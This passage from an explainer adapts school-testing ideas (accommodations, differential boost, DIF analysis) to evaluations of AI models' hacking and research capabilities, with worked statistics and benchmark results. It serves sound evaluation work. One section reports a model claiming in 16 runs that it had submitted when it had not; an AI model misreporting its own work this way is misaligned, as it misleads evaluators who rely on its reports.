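| 54 | 54 → 60 | 36 → 54 | The slow reader gains more |
| 45 | 45 → 60 | 30 → 45 | Both gain equally |
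| 30 | 30 → 45 | 20 → 30 | The fluent reader gains more |

The pupils and the proportion of extra time are the same in every row. Only the standard time limit changes, and it determines whether the results fit the interaction hypothesis, a differential boost, or neither. The last row resembles experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, who deliberately set limits so strict that everyone was short of time even with the extension. In those experiments, students without disabilities gained more than students with disabilities.

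Real pupils also differ in what they know, and extra time can't make up for missing knowledge. Cuff and colleagues describe a mathematics study in which extra time helped pupils with learning disabilities more than their classmates on problem-solving questions, which required more reading and writing, but helped their classmates more on computation and concepts. The researchers suggested that the pupils with learning disabilities didn't know enough to answer all of the computation and concepts questions, however long they had.

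### Unfair advantage or a barrier for everyone

When extra time also raises the scores of students without disabilities, its critics conclude that it gives an unfair advantage to whoever gets it. Education Week (2025) cites a 2021 review that found more than 80% of students diagnosed with ADHD receive extra time, although few studies have tested whether it suits them. In two that did, students scored higher with more time whether or not they had the diagnosis.

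The other reading is that the time limit was a barrier for all of them. Sireci and colleagues wrote in a 2005 article that Tindal quotes that when pupils with disabilities gain significantly more but their classmates also gain, standard conditions could be "too stringent for all students". On this reading, the remedy is to relax the limit for everyone, provided that speed is not part of the target skill. Lovett likewise advises testers who find a general benefit to check again whether the accommodation compromises the target skill, or to consider building it into the test for everyone.

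Gains in both groups can't settle the dispute. In the 45-minute row of the table, both pupils would gain 15 points from extra time. If only the slow reader gets it, both score 45, which is the right result for two pupils who know the same material. But if she gets double time, she finishes the test and scores 60 against the fluent reader's 45. Whether the accommodation is fair depends on how her score with extra time compares with an equally knowledgeable pupil's score in standard time, and therefore on how much extra time she gets. Cuff and colleagues found no empirical basis for the 25% extra time usually given in England.

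To find out whether students got too much extra time, researchers need a measure from outside the test. A research programme in the 1980s used college grades. Some students with disabilities had up to 12 hours for the SAT, an American admissions test that normally took about three. Students who reported learning disabilities later earned lower college grades than their SAT scores predicted, and the gap was wider for those who had taken more time. Their college grades were in line with their high-school grades, which suggests that the long extensions had inflated their SAT scores.

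This is better evidence of an unfair advantage than a gain in both groups would be, but it isn't conclusive. The National Research Council notes that students with disabilities may also get lower grades because colleges give them too little support. High schools may also give them too little support, so the match between the two sets of grades doesn't rule out this explanation. The finding also concerns time extensions far longer than 25% or 50%.

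Many pupils don't use the extra time they are allowed. Michigan State University's *Do students use extended-time testing accommodations?* (2023) describes a study of a national test in which nearly 60% of middle-school pupils with disabilities were eligible for extra time but fewer than 29% used it. Those who used it scored significantly higher, but they had not been chosen at random and may have been more motivated or better prepared. Researchers at Teachers College, Columbia University, found that most pupils who used the extra period gained no additional points during it. Extra time might still help pupils who never use it, because knowing it is available could reduce anxiety.

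### Why a boost does not settle validity

The National Research Council uses a spelling test to show that even a perfect interaction doesn't make an accommodation valid. Pupils write down words they hear. A week later they take an equally difficult test and are allowed to ask for a dictionary. Suppose pupils learning English then score higher and native speakers do not. The result fits the interaction hypothesis, but looking up a word is a different skill from spelling it. The native speakers may have gained nothing because they were reluctant to ask or were already close to full marks.

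A differential boost isn't necessary for valid scores either. In the 45-minute row of the extra-time table, the accommodation produces no differential boost but makes the slow reader's score comparable with the fluent reader's. Similarly, if native speakers also do better on a science test when its convoluted sentences are simplified, that doesn't make the new scores of pupils learning English invalid, because the old wording may have been a barrier for both groups.

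Group averages are also a poor guide to how an accommodation affects any one student. Cuff and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of extra time on individual students with learning disabilities ranged from large and negative to large and positive. An accommodation with no average effect could still be essential for a few students.

Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, therefore argue that differential boost is the wrong place to start. They propose that testers first consider which access skills a pupil lacks, then find available changes that address them, and finally check whether those changes alter the target skill. For the 12-year-old, the missing access skill is reading, the available change is to read the questions aloud, and the target skill stays the same if the test covers only mathematics. For a reading test, the first two steps give the same answers,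 but the third may rule the change out. Reading the passage aloud removes the target skill from the test if it is meant to measure decoding, but may be acceptable if the test is meant to measure comprehension of any language, spoken or written.

This approach leads to the right conclusion about the dictionary, while looking only at the boost does not. But it relies on judgement about what a test is meant to measure, and experts can disagree about that. Researchers still need experiments to find out whether a change that seems harmless has side effects and whether it helps at all.

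The National Research Council recommends combining this kind of argument with evidence from outside the test. If the accommodated and standard scores measure the same skill, they should relate in the same way to an independent measure of that skill. In 2002, Weston tested this with fourth-graders who took two matched mathematics tests, one on paper and one read aloud. He expected the accommodated scores to agree better with teachers' ratings of the pupils' mathematics, and found slight support for this. But teachers' ratings are unreliable, so a weak relationship could reflect poor ratings as easily as a poor test.

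An accommodation that doesn't change the score is also ambiguous. If the 12-year-old still scores 45 after someone reads the questions aloud, she may not know the mathematics, or she may have run out of time or had trouble following the spoken questions. Her teacher could give her the same calculations without words or a time limit. If she gets them wrong, reading was not her only problem. If she gets them right, the teacher still has to find out whether she struggles to understand the questions or to turn them into mathematics.

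## Accommodation experiments with AI models

An evaluator can run the read-aloud experiment on a model. Suppose the scaffold that Model X used for its 100 hacking exercises required every command to be in an unusual markup and cut off long output. The evaluator writes a second scaffold that accepts ordinary commands and lets the model page through long output. Model X and a reference model that already handles the original scaffold easily then attempt the exercises with each scaffold. Model X should gain much more than the reference model if the new scaffold only removes a barrier, but both should gain if it makes the exercises themselves easier.

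An evaluator can give a model the same exercise with and without an accommodation, as often as the budget allows, because the model keeps nothing between runs unless someone saves its notes. In this respect models are better subjects than pupils, for whom researchers need matched tests or matched groups because pupils remember the questions when they retake a test.

### What counts as an accommodation

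Attackers can choose a scaffold with clear tool syntax, so clearer syntax is an accommodation. A larger budget of tokens or steps usually is too, because attackers can buy more computation, but not if the risk model describes an attack that must finish before defenders react. A hint that names the file with the flaw is not an accommodation, because finding that file is part of the skill being tested.

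The same information can give away part of the solution in one test and be a fair starting point in another. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the model has to write an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one. At level 0 it gets only the code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a trace of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the repair. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 because the two higher levels leak parts of the solution. But real attackers study published repairs to attack systems that have not installed them yet. If a test is meant to measure that danger, level 3 is the realistic condition and the repair is fair to provide.

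Evaluators often accommodate one model without treating the change as an experiment. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, limited each response to 2,000 tokens but allowed OpenAI's o1-preview 32,768 because it often returned nothing under the lower limit. That was sensible, but the other models didn't get the higher limit, so nobody can say whether it would have helped them too.

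### The arithmetic for Model X

Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Solved, original scaffold | Solved, new scaffold | Gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 25 | 3.27 |
| Reference model | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 5 | 1.22 |

The odds are the number of exercises solved divided by the number failed. Model X's odds rise from 20/80 to 45/55, a factor of 3.27. The reference model's odds rise from 50/50 to 55/45, a factor of 1.22. The ratio of these factors is 3.27 / 1.22 = 2.68. It would be 1 if the new scaffold had helped both models equally.

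To see whether chance could explain a ratio of 2.68, the evaluator takes its logarithm and divides by the standard error, which comes from the eight counts of solved and failed exercises:

SE = √(1/20 + 1/80 + 1/45 + 1/55 + 1/50 + 1/50 + 1/55 + 1/45) ≈ 0.43

z = ln(2.68) / 0.43 ≈ 2.3

That result (*p* ≈ 0.02) passes the usual 5% threshold, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 6.2, so the boost could be slight or very large. It also misses the stricter threshold of *p* below 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of people using AI, recommends for novel causal claims.

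This calculation treats all 400 results as independent, and they aren't. Both models attempted the same 100 exercises twice, and an easy exercise tends to produce a success every time. A paired analysis uses this. For each exercise *i*, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the evaluator computes

dᵢ = (Model X, new − Model X, original) − (reference, new − reference, original)

The average of dᵢ is 0.20, or 20 points. Suppose Model X solved 30 exercises only with the new scaffold and 5 only with the original one, while the reference model solved 10 only with the new scaffold and 5 only with the original. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the standard error is 6.6 points and z is 3.0. If the same results were treated as independent, the standard error would be 9.5 points and z would be 2.1. Pairing helps because the difficulty of each exercise cancels out. Running every exercise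 ten times would make each dᵢ more precise, but the evaluator would still have 100 exercises, not 1,000.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a paired analysis of this kind to public results on 500 real software bugs. It compared pairs of scaffolds across pairs of models, and resampled the bugs 100,000 times to estimate the error. Six of nine interactions were significant after correction for multiple tests. In one, the leading scaffold fixed 95 more bugs than the other with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. The results came from teams that chose their own models and put in different amounts of work, so they don't show what the scaffolds caused.

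### Ceilings and scales

An interaction can appear on one scale and vanish on another, as two more invented pairs show.

| Model X | Reference model | Boost in points | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 30 | 95 → 97 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 5 → 15 | 50 → 60 | 0 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the reference model is close to the ceiling and has only five points left to gain, so counting points shows a boost that the odds don't. In the second row, counting points hides a boost that the odds do show. A floor can hide a boost on any scale, because removing the barrier changes nothing if every exercise that Model X fails is also far beyond its skill. Exercises of medium difficulty for both models are therefore the most informative.

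Choosing a reference model with the same original score avoids the problem of scale. Suppose a model that is weaker at hacking but fluent with the original scaffold also starts at 20, and rises to 22 while Model X rises to 45. Model X then gained more on any scale that keeps scores in order. Selecting reference models this way is a proposal, but Cybench contains a pair with equal original scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each solved 17.5% of the exercises with the standard scaffold. With a scaffold that gave them fuller control of the terminal, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the richer terminal was also more complicated to use. But with only 40 exercises, Claude solved one more and GPT-4o three fewer, which could easily be luck.

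### An early result: Hu and Frank

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the incidental demands of a test affect weaker models more, as they do young children. They gave 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters a more demanding and a less demanding version of four kinds of task. For grammar and word prediction, the model had to answer a question in the more demanding version, while the researchers read off its probabilities in the less demanding one. For number-pattern puzzles and trick questions, the model had to write the answer in the more demanding version, but only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives in the less demanding one.

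The gap between the two methods was smaller for larger models. The interaction between size and method was significant for number patterns (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for trick questions. One family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the less demanding method revealed its abilities earlier.

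Guessing could account for part of the result on number patterns. A model that knows nothing scores about zero when it has to write the answer but sometimes picks the right one from a list by luck, while a strong model has little room to improve when given the list. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because chance is 50% with either method, but that result is the weakest of the three. Model size is also a rough measure of how easily a model handles the interface, since larger models usually have more of the target skill too.

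The grammar finding also holds for models that differ more in ability. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested it on Google's Gemma 3 models before any training for conversation. In the best-resourced languages, the gap between the two methods fell from 0.473 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.070 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But larger models don't always perform better on a test. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a study of 31 models, an instruction to be brief reversed some rankings of small and large models, so an evaluator can't choose a reference model by size alone.

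### Tests on current models

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) is the closest current experiment on reasoning budget. An agent heats a simulated plate of unknown material, fits a supplied simulator to the temperatures, and reports three properties, each with a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. In the hard tasks, the supplied simulator omits some of the physics, such as the effect of a glued joint in the plate. At default settings, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's 94%. With more reasoning, Opus reached 97% and Astra 100%.

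Astra was so close to the ceiling that these percentages can't show that it improved. But the researchers also used a score that combines the width of the ranges with a penalty for misses, which leaves more room for improvement. By that score, Opus improved by a factor of 28 and Astra by a factor of 2.1. The extra reasoning provided no information about the physics and raised the cost of an Opus run from $0.14 to $1.54, which hardly anyone would find prohibitive. An evaluator who tested Opus only at its default setting would have badly underestimated it.

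Three older or smaller models showed no detectable gain. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, barely used the extra room, writing only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much as before. The third, Gemma 4 31B, wrote about ten times as much and still didn't improve, which is better evidence that it lacked the skill.

Changing the answer format can reverse a finding. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model did worse than the original on commonsense questions, with a headline deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned versions led by 1.7 points, and the researchers withdrew the claim. The original model was a good reference because it shared almost everything with the versions under test. The letter-only format did not work for logic questions, where the original model's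 score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it needed to write out its reasoning.

Designing a change around one model's mistakes can by itself create an interaction. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), models managed two simulated workers who bought parts and built desk lamps. A one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 2.2 to 4.6. But the researchers had revised the hint after watching Sol fail, and they warn that it may help Sol more than other models. An evaluator who repairs the scaffold after reading only Model X's transcripts could run into the same problem. It would be fairer to read both models' transcripts, on separate development exercises.

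Interactions between model and scaffold are sometimes small. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), they explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores on safety benchmarks. But the scaffold moved one DeepSeek model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points, so the effect on the particular model an evaluator has to clear can be large even when the average is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds and found that one scaffold tripled the gap between two of the models, but it used only 15 tasks, so chance may account for much of that result.

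Researchers often don't run accommodation experiments. For example, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) attributes some surprisingly low scores, including those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, to an unfamiliar format rather than missing capacity, but leaves the obvious check, changing the format, for later work.

### Control tasks

A control task tests only the interface. The evaluator builds one by removing the hacking from an exercise that Model X failed. For a debugger exercise, the evaluator could place a string in the program's memory, tell the model the address, and ask it to read the string with the debugger and submit it. The scaffold, the limits and the grader stay the same. The reference model should attempt the control tasks too, because if both models fail, the tasks may be broken.

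If Model X fails the control tasks, its failures on the real exercises are weak evidence about its hacking skill. The evaluator should still read the transcripts, since the model may have refused because a debugger looked suspicious. Passing the control tasks shows that the model can perform those operations under those conditions. Twenty successes in 20 attempts would support a success rate of at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

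About 30% of the tasks in SciResearch-Eval were controls, in which nothing was wrong with the simulator. All nine models did very well on them, using the same tools and report format as in the hard tasks. Trouble with the tools is therefore unlikely to explain why seven of the nine did badly when physics was missing.

Some control tasks check whether the model understood what to do. In the n-back test of memory, the test-taker says whether each letter matches the one *n* places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that Llama 3.1 70B could infer the task from the instructions, while Gemma 2 27B also needed demonstrations. Qwen 1.5 14B misunderstood the task even with demonstrations, so its low score did not measure its memory.

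A model can pass control tasks and still fail harder tasks because of the interface. If Model X gets each step's syntax right 99% of the time and one error ends the run, it passes a 10-step control task 90% of the time but gets through a 200-step exercise only 13% of the time. Longer exercises also produce more output for the scaffold to cut short, and the model has to remember the syntax while it works on a difficult problem.

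Some faults appear only under heavy load. When Weston and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 33 of 198 runs reached the limit on total input and ended without a submission, though in 16 of those 33 the model stated that it had submitted. With the limit doubled, 22 of the 33 runs ended in a submission. At the default effort setting, every run ended in a submission, so control tasks at that setting would have missed the fault.

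A stricter control would keep the real exercise but give Model X the full solution in plain language to carry out. This is a proposal for hacking tests, although the hint in *Memphis* served a similar purpose, since Sol's 9.2 lamps showed that the simulator allowed success. Even this control is easier than the real exercise, because a model can pay more attention to syntax when it doesn't also have to work out the solution.

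### How much help a model needs

Evaluators can also help with the target skill, as long as they record how much help they give. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided agent tasks into milestones and measured how much expert help the agents needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, recommends milestones because they capture gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

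The amount of help is worth measuring because it indicates how often a model would succeed without help. Suppose that at three points in an exercise Model X proposes eight next commands, and an expert picks the only good one. Each choice among eight supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, so the expert has supplied at most 9 bits. Picking at random, the model would choose correctly all three times in about one run in 8³ = 512. A model that needed ten such choices, or 30 bits, would succeed in about one run in a billion. Both models would probably score zero in ten attempts, but an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of success with the first and practically none with the second.

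Cybench divides each exercise into questions, such as which file contains the credentials, and ends with a request for the hidden string. Without the questions to guide them, o1-preview solved 10% of the exercises and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 7.5%, a difference of one exercise. When the models worked through the questions in order, o1-preview answered 46.8% correctly and Gemini 11.7%, so o1-preview could do far more of the work than Gemini even though their pass-or-fail scores were almost equal.

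These results are from 2024, and the strongest systems now solve more than 80% of the whole exercises in a subset of 33. *CT0* (2026) reports that the questions still separate models when each gets one attempt and a small budget, and that the strongest reference model scores 56.1%. The small budget probably explains part of this result. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives credit for 16 stages of an attack, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses these stages to measure how often a model gets beyond the middle tier, where several public models had stalled.

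Giving a model help can also show which part of a task it fails at. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems the address of a web application, then added the pages that contained flaws, and finally the type of each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 16.1% of the flaws with the address alone and 33.0% with the most help. Finding the flaws was therefore an obstacle, but two thirds of the attempts failed even when the model was given the page and type of each flaw. Those failures could come from weak exploitation skill or a remaining interface problem, and more hints about the flaws could not show which.

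An evaluator could separate interface failure from missing capability by first giving the model help with the interface, then help with the hacking. No study appears to have combined the two kinds of help in this way, so the interpretations below are a proposal.

| Least help with which Model X succeeds | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|
| Clearer tool syntax | The interface caused the failure |
| Clearer syntax and the file with the flaw | It can exploit the flaw but did not find it |
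| Clearer syntax and a full solution in plain language | It can use the interface but lacks the hacking skill |
| No help is enough | The interface or the exercise still blocks it |

*Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model growing portions of a worked solution, and for 68–75% of problems the chance of success did not rise steadily with more help. Evaluators therefore need several runs at each level of help. A partial score can also rise without the answer improving. In one case from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent scored 0.31 alone, 0.62 when given the correct data and 0.85 when told the right algorithm, but with the algorithm named it used its own wrong data and still got the wrong answer.

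The timing of help also matters, because waiting until a model stalls avoids giving it help it didn't need. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, released hints only when the agent had stalled. One model reached a single milestone in 1,000 turns without hints, but reached every milestone within 758 turns with them.

### No reference model is known to be free of the barrier

The design assumes that the original interface doesn't limit the reference model's performance, and nobody can fully verify that. A high score doesn't establish it, because the model might have scored higher with a better interface. A newer model isn't a safe choice either. Weston and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, their most accurate model at default settings, rejected a change to the tool list, although the other models had accepted the change. A barrier can also affect only one model. In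 CyberGym, o4-mini often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation, which Wang and colleagues did not see in any other model.

Using several reference models from different developers is safer than using one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers tune some scaffolds to their own models, so a reference model from the scaffold's own developer may perform unusually well with it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds when the aim is to evaluate the model itself. If several improved scaffolds each help Model X more than they help any reference model, a quirk of one model or scaffold is unlikely to explain the difference.

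Evaluators could also make a reference model by training a copy of Model X on harmless tasks in the original interface, so that the copy differed mainly in its ease with the scaffold. They could check the whole design by giving a capable hacker a deliberately awkward scaffold and seeing whether the experiment detected the barrier. Both are proposals, and the training might also change the copy in other ways.

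An imperfect reference model weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If the barrier also affects the reference model, the new scaffold raises that model's score too, and the boost looks smaller than it should. Model X's 20-point boost would then be an underestimate, unless ceilings or a one-sided repair created it. But if both models had gained 25 points, the evaluator could not tell whether the scaffold had made hacking easier or had removed a barrier for both.

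That uncertainty matters less for a safety decision than it does in a school, because Model X's score doesn't have to be comparable with another model's. If the new scaffold reveals nothing about the flaws and an attacker could build it, an attacker could use Model X to solve 45 exercises, regardless of how the reference model scores. The developer can then no longer use the earlier score of 20 to conclude that Model X lacks the capability. The reference model helps to explain the increase and to detect a change that revealed more than the evaluator intended.

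## How differential item functioning analysis works

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks, for each question or exercise (an "item"), whether test-takers from two groups who have the same ability also have the same chance of getting it right. This can help identify which items a bad interface affects, whereas an accommodation experiment measures only how much the total score changes. For example, Model X's rise from 20 to 45 solved exercises could come from a small gain on every exercise or a large gain on the ones with long output.

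School testers mostly use DIF analysis to look for questions that are unfair to girls, ethnic minorities or pupils still learning the language. They call the group they are worried about the focal group and the other one the reference group. The groups can also be defined by how people or models took the same test.

### Why a raw difference is not enough

Suppose models of varied ability attempt a hacking test, in 90 runs through a good interface and 90 through a poor one. On one exercise, runs with a low total score succeed 30% of the time, those with a middling score 60% and those with a high score 90%, whichever interface they used. If the good-interface group has 10 low, 20 middling and 60 high scorers, and the other group has 60, 20 and 10, then the first group solves the exercise in 69 runs (77%) and the second in 39 (43%). The exercise has no DIF, and the 33-point gap comes entirely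 from the mix of low, middling and high scorers in each group. Testing specialists call a real difference in ability between groups "impact", to distinguish it from DIF.

*Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators, describes two cases in which comparing total scores would have given the wrong answer about whether questions work differently for two groups. The first uses real data from a 20-question test about how the body keeps its internal conditions stable. The 246 men averaged 12.70 and the 405 women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, but three different DIF methods flagged none of the questions, and the tutorial attributes the gap to a real difference in understanding. The second case is simulated, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores had exactly the same distribution. Two of the 20 questions still worked differently for the two groups, and all three methods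 flagged them.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The most widely used method goes back to a 1959 paper on biostatistics by Mantel and Haenszel. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score and, for the item under study, makes a small table in each band:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A | B |
| Focal group | C | D |

N is the number of test-takers in the band. Within a band, the odds of a correct answer are A/B for the reference group and C/D for the focal group, so the odds ratio is AD/BC. The analyst then combines the bands into one common odds ratio:

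α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

This is a weighted average of the odds ratios in the separate bands. A value of 1 means no DIF, and a value above 1 means the item favours the reference group.

Another invented exercise from the hacking test also has 90 runs through each interface, but each group has 30 runs in every band. The good-interface runs are the reference group.

| Score band | Good interface, correct / wrong | Poor interface, correct / wrong | AD/N | BC/N |
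|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 20 | 4 / 26 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Middle | 20 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| High | 27 / 3 | 20 / 10 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| Sum | | | 15.5 | 4.0 |

The common odds ratio is 15.5 / 4.0 = 3.875. At the same total score, the odds of solving this exercise are almost four times as high through the good interface.

ETS, a large American testing organisation, converts this ratio to what it calls the delta scale:

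Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

For this exercise, Δ = −2.35 × ln(3.875) ≈ −3.18. The minus sign means the item is harder for the focal group. By convention, an absolute value below 1 is negligible (category A), 1 to 1.5 is moderate (B), and 1.5 or more is large (C). *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these thresholds into odds. A delta of −1 is an odds ratio of about 1.53, so where the reference group has a 50% chance of success, the focal group has just under 40%. At −1.5, the ratio is 1.89 and the focal group's chance is about 35%. At −3.18, the focal group's chance would be about 21%.

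An item's category depends on statistical significance as well as the size of its delta. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) sets out the full rules, under which a B item's delta must also differ significantly from zero, and a C item's delta must be significantly greater than 1 in absolute value. These conditions matter in small samples. With 90 runs in each group, a similar exercise with no DIF would have a delta greater than 1 in absolute value about a fifth of the time by chance. The invented exercise meets the condition for C, since the 95% interval for its delta runs from about −4.9 to −1.5.

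An analyst who tests 100 exercises at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms. In *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, the testing company ACT ran simulations in which the Mantel-Haenszel procedure produced false alarms at about the expected rate. If an analyst flags only about 5% of the exercises, many of those flags may be due to chance. *Checking Equity* recommends a standard correction for multiple tests.

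### Logistic regression, and DIF that changes with ability

Logistic regression is a way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several variables. For DIF, the analyst fits this equation to each item:

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

Here θ is the matching score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the group makes no difference once the score is known, and the item has no DIF.

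If only β₂ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform, meaning that one group's odds of success are lower by the same factor at every level of ability. A graph of the chance of success against total score then has two curves of the same shape, one shifted sideways. The exercise in the table is close to uniform, with odds ratios of 3.25, 4.0 and 4.5 in the three bands. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 converts it to the delta scale, so a β₂ of −1.35 matches the delta of −3.18.

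If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the size of the disadvantage depends on ability. The two curves have different slopes and may cross. An interface with a menu of ready-made commands might help weak models but hinder strong ones. Suppose 10 of 30 low scorers solve an exercise through the plain interface and 20 of 30 through the menu. Among middling scorers, 15 of 30 solve it either way, and among high scorers, 20 of 30 solve it through the plain interface and 10 of 30 through the menu. The odds ratios, plain to menu, are then 0.25, 1 and 4. The common odds ratio is exactly 1 and delta is 0, so the Mantel-Haenszel procedure detects no DIF, although the interface changed the odds fourfold for both low and high scorers. Logistic regression would detect the difference through β₃, given enough runs.

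Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a large effect. One common measure of effect size for logistic regression is ΔR², roughly the extra share of variation that the group terms explain. An item with a ΔR² of 0.10 is negligible by the cut-offs that Zumbo and Thomas proposed in 1997 (0.13 and 0.26) but large by those that Jodoin and Gierl proposed in 2001 (0.035 and 0.07). Cichrová and colleagues ran a large simulation to make the different methods consistent, and advise against relying on the older cut-offs. Anyone who reports that an item has "large DIF" should therefore name the measure and the cut-off.

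### Item response theory, anchors and purification

The total score is only a stand-in for ability, and any faulty items distort it. In item response theory, statisticians treat ability as an unseen quantity and estimate it together with the properties of each item. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review the main models. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

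log odds of success = θ − b

The model represents DIF as an extra term, δ, that applies to one group on one item. More elaborate versions let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, and allow for guessing, but they need more data. *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 people per group for the version with guessing. The biology data included only 246 men, and the researchers had to drop one question to get a good fit.

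Because the model lets the two groups differ in average ability, the analyst needs a fixed point for comparing them. This is usually a set of anchor items, which the analyst assumes work the same way in both groups. A bad anchor can make sound items look biased. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items. The first three work identically in both groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If the analyst picks the fifth item as the anchor, and so assumes it has no DIF, the model's estimate of the focal group's average ability rises by 0.8 to compensate, and the first three items look 0.8 too hard for that group.

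| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Apparent DIF with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both rows fit the answers equally well, so checking how well the model fits won't expose the mistake.

When nobody knows which items are sound, analysts often use purification. They match on the total score, flag the items that show DIF, drop those from the matching score and repeat until the set of flagged items stops changing. Other methods choose the scale that minimizes the total size of the DIF effects. In Wallin and Huang's example, this amounts to taking the median effect as zero, which gives the right answer because three of the five items are sound. All these methods rely on an assumption about how the faults are spread over the items, and purification works only if the items left at the end are sound. Zwick, Ye and Isham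 (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF Analysis*, found in simulations that purification doesn't always make the results more accurate.

### A barrier that lowers every item

For anyone trying to detect interface failure, the most serious weakness of DIF analysis is that it cannot see a barrier that affects all items alike. Suppose the poor interface lowers the log odds of success by the same amount, *c*, on every exercise. Then for runs through that interface

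log odds of success = θ − b − c = (θ − c) − b

The right-hand side is the prediction for a less able test-taker using a good interface. If *c* is 1, a model with ability 1 performs on the poor interface exactly as a model with ability 0 does on the good one. On an exercise of difficulty 0, both succeed half the time.

Matching on total score makes this worse, because it pairs those two models. They have the same expected total and the same chance of solving each exercise, so the analysis flags none of them. An evaluator might then report that the exercises work equally well through both interfaces and that the models on the poor one are worse at hacking, when the interface caused the whole drop in their scores.

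*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) states that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish DIF from a difference in ability between the groups, and more data would not help. When items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers, a barrier stays hidden if it lowers performance on each item in proportion to that sharpness.

A barrier that affects most items, but not all, can make the analysis flag the unaffected items instead of the affected ones. If the poor interface lowers the log odds by 1 on 80 of the 100 exercises and leaves the other 20 unchanged, matching on total score removes roughly the average loss, 0.8. The 80 affected exercises then look only 0.2 too hard, a delta of about −0.5, which is negligible. The 20 unaffected ones look 0.8 too easy, a delta of about +1.9, which is large. Purification would remove those 20 and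 match on the 80 affected exercises.

To detect such a barrier, the evaluator needs an anchor that the barrier doesn't affect. This could be a set of exercises known, on other grounds, to work equally well through both interfaces, or a measure of the same skill that doesn't depend on the suspect interface. *Checking Equity* describes a study by Noble and colleagues that did something similar with fifth-graders in Massachusetts. The researchers took six science questions that experts suspected were unfair and interviewed children who had taken the test to find out what they knew. On five of the six, pupils from poor families and pupils learning English were more likely than other pupils to answer wrongly even when they had shown in the interview that they understood the science. Because the interviews didn't depend on reading the test questions, they could have exposed a problem with all six.

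AI models allow a simpler basis for comparison, because the same model can take the test through both interfaces. The evaluator can compare success rates on each exercise directly, or match runs on each model's score through the good interface. Matching on the score from whichever interface a run used would lose this advantage.

### What a flag leaves open

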